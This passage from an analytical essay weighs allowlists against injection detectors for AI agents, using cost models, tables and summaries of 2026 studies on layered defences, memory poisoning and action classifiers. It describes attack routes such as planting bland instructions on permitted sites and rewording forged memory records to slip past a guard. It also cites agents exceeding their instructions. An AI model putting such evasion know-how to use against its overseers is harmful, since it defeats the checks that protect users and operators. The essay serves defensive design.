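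The formula leaves out upkeep. If an administrator spends $40 worth of time on the list each day, the break-even cost of a miss rises by about $310.

If attackers adapt to the detector and d falls to 10%, the break-even drops considerably, to about 470. But attackers can also adapt to the list, by posting on permitted sites or taking over a supplier's mailbox. With d at 10% and q at 50%, the break-even is about 1,000.

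Having no gate at all may also do less harm than either rule. Against fixed attacks, the detector is the best of the three options when a miss does as much harm as about 120 to 3,100 wrong refusals. Below that range, its false alarms do more harm than the attacks it stops. With d at 10%, the detector is never the best option. Having no gate is best until a miss does as much harm as about 530 wrong refusals, and above that, the allowlist is.

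M is an average over all hostile items that get in, including those the model ignores, so a resistant model lowers it. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models without extra safeguards. If each refusal cost a dollar and the model followed 0.09% of the attacks it read, a successful attack would have to cost about $3.5 million before the allowlist became cheaper than the detector. The 0.09% rate is probably too low, because the attacks were developed against an older model.

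### A payroll agent and a research agent

The values of u and q depend heavily on the agent's job. A payroll agent deals with the company's staff database, a bank and the tax authority, so a short list can cover nearly everything. An agent that researches questions on the open web constantly needs pages nobody has listed. The table keeps p at 0.0001 and f at 1%, and its values of u and q are assumptions.

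| Agent and allowlist | u | q | Break-even M/R, d = 82.2% | Break-even M/R, d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 5% | 5% | 3,100 | 470 |
| Payroll agent, normal month | 0.5% | 1% | List always cheaper | List always cheaper |
| Payroll agent, while changing banks | 2% | 1% | 600 | 110 |
| Research agent, short list of reputable sites | 40% | 10% | 50,000 | 4,900 |
| Research agent, long list that includes forums | 20% | 30% | Detector always cheaper | 3,200 |

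In a normal month, the payroll agent's allowlist produces fewer wrong refusals and fewer wrong admissions than the detector. If the company changes banks and forgets to update the list, the extra refusals are probably still worth accepting, because a single attack could divert a month's salaries.

Adding forums to the research agent's list halves the refusals in this example, but it triples the share of attacks that come through permitted sites, and the list then lets in more attacks than the detector does. The base rate may also be lower than the table assumes. Khodayari and colleagues measured a rate of one page in 124,000, which would make all the break-even values about twelve times higher.

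A wrong refusal may cost the research agent very little, since another page often has the same information. If a refused page wastes two cents of computing, a break-even ratio of 50,000 corresponds to a miss that costs $1,000. A payroll agent, by contrast, has no substitute for a refused bank confirmation.

The detector's 1% false-positive rate may also be too low for the open web. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes retraining Prompt Guard 2 to catch attacks hidden in several kinds of text, including Wikipedia articles. As the detector learned to catch the Wikipedia attacks, its false-positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%, while the rate on every other kind of text stayed at or below 3%. For an agent that reads mostly Wikipedia, a detector like this would refuse more content than the short allowlist in the table.

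### A detector and a list together

A company could also combine the two rules, either by requiring every item to pass both checks or by admitting listed items automatically and running the detector on the rest. The table uses the office agent's figures and assumes that the detector's errors are independent of whether an item is on the list.

| Arrangement | Hostile items admitted in 100 days | Harmless items refused per day |
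|---|---|---|
| Detector on every item | 17.8 | 100 |
| Allowlist alone | 5 | 500 |
| Items must pass both | 0.9 | 595 |
| Listed items admitted, detector on the rest | 21.9 | 5 |

Adding a detector behind the list causes 95 more refusals a day and is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than about 2,300 refusals. The list alone is better than the detector alone only if a miss does more harm than 3,100 refusals. On these figures, a company for which a miss is harmful enough to justify an allowlist should also put a detector behind it. This depends on the detector working, because if d falls to 10%, adding it is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than about 19,000 refusals.

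Running the detector only on items that aren't on the allowlist nearly eliminates wrong refusals and admits only slightly more attacks than running it on everything. This suits an agent whose mistakes do little harm.

### When both checks miss the same attack

The 0.9 in the table comes from multiplying 5% by 17.8%, which is correct only if the two checks fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this assumption on gates that review an agent's actions, using 560 actions that a gate should block. Fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions and a language model judge missed 10.5%. If they failed independently, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and the measured figure was 1.3%. For two language models that each missed 10.5%, the expected figure was 1.1%, but the measured figure was 5.2%.

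Two language models probably have trouble with many of the same cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that two filters that can't parse transliterated Telugu will both miss an attack written in it. An allowlist and a detector have less in common, since the allowlist checks the source and the detector checks the wording. But Yang did not show that even the rules and the judge were independent, and the test had no adaptive attacker. An attacker who knows about both checks can get past them by putting a bland, well-disguised instruction on a permitted site.

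A filter for agents' memories provides an example of layers that add nothing against a particular attack. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, first built an attack that writes false records into an agent's memory. A typical record says that another part of the system has already validated a batch of patient data, so the agent skips the validation. Their defence, SENTINEL, has five layers:

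1. A keyword filter looks for words such as "skip" and "bypass".
2. A second layer labels each entry according to its declared source.
3. A third rejects entries whose source label is too suspect.
4. A fourth looks for further suspicious phrases and calculates a risk score.
5. The last layer, called the Reasoning Guard, looks for signs of a forged record, such as a claim to match more past runs than the memory contains.

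With all five layers, none of 50 attacks on the medical-records agent succeeded. Removing any one of the first four layers made no difference, but removing the fifth let every attack through. The false records avoided the forbidden words and listed the agent as their source, so each of the first four layers missed all of them.

SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless records, so its false-positive rate is probably below 1%. But the Reasoning Guard searches for phrases taken from the attack's own templates. It gave little protection when Karamchandani and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew those phrases and reworded the records. The first four layers may still stop cruder attacks.

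### How layers multiply refusals

An item has to pass every layer to enter the context, so adding a layer can stop more attacks but can also refuse more harmless items. If the layers' errors are independent, two layers with false-positive rates f₁ and f₂ refuse a share 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) of harmless items, which is close to f₁ + f₂ when both rates are small.

Wrong refusals can do much more harm in practice. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 combinations and orderings of up to four defences on AgentDojo, along with an agent with no defences.

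| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attacks succeeding | Adaptive attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | – |
| Two: delimiters around outside text and a limit on available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Four: marking outside text, two text cleaners and a check on tool calls | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The four-layer combination reached zero successful attacks largely because the agent could hardly do anything. Its first two defences together allowed 57.5% of harmless tasks, and its last two allowed 50%. If the defences had blocked tasks independently, about 36% of tasks would have passed all four, but only 5% did. Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the layers. For example, one defence might remove text that a later one needed to approve a tool call. Repairing these interactions raised completion to 35%, with no successful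 attacks in the fixed test.

A plain allowlist is less likely to interfere with a detector in this way, because it admits or drops each item without rewriting it. Adding text cleaners would bring the problem back.

### Restricting the agent instead of blocking the item

A company could treat flagged items as systems with provenance labels treat outside text, letting them in but limiting what the agent may do afterwards. If the detector wrongly flagged a client's invitation, the assistant could still summarise the meeting. The false alarm would cause trouble only if the task also involved a restricted action, such as emailing a file outside the company.

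If this cuts the average cost of a false alarm to a tenth of R, the company can accept ten times as many false alarms for the same money, so it could lower the detector's threshold and catch more attacks. But the restrictions, like other limits on action, would not stop a planted sentence from biasing the summary, and an attacker could send suspicious text just to make the agent less useful. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graded system of this kind, in which outside content carries labels and passes through several stages instead of one filter.

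Claude Code's auto mode already uses a milder version. A probe scans tool results for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning to the agent's context without removing the text. A separate classifier then reviews the agent's riskier actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so text that fooled the agent can't reach the classifier directly. A single piece of text is therefore less likely to defeat both checks, although a hijacked agent can still request an action that looks reasonable.

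In Anthropic's tests, the action classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. If errors are independent, about a third of sessions with 100 tool calls would have at least one wrong block. The agent receives each refusal as a tool result and can try another approach, so most false alarms lead to only one retry. The program stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If each block ended the session, long tasks would often fail.
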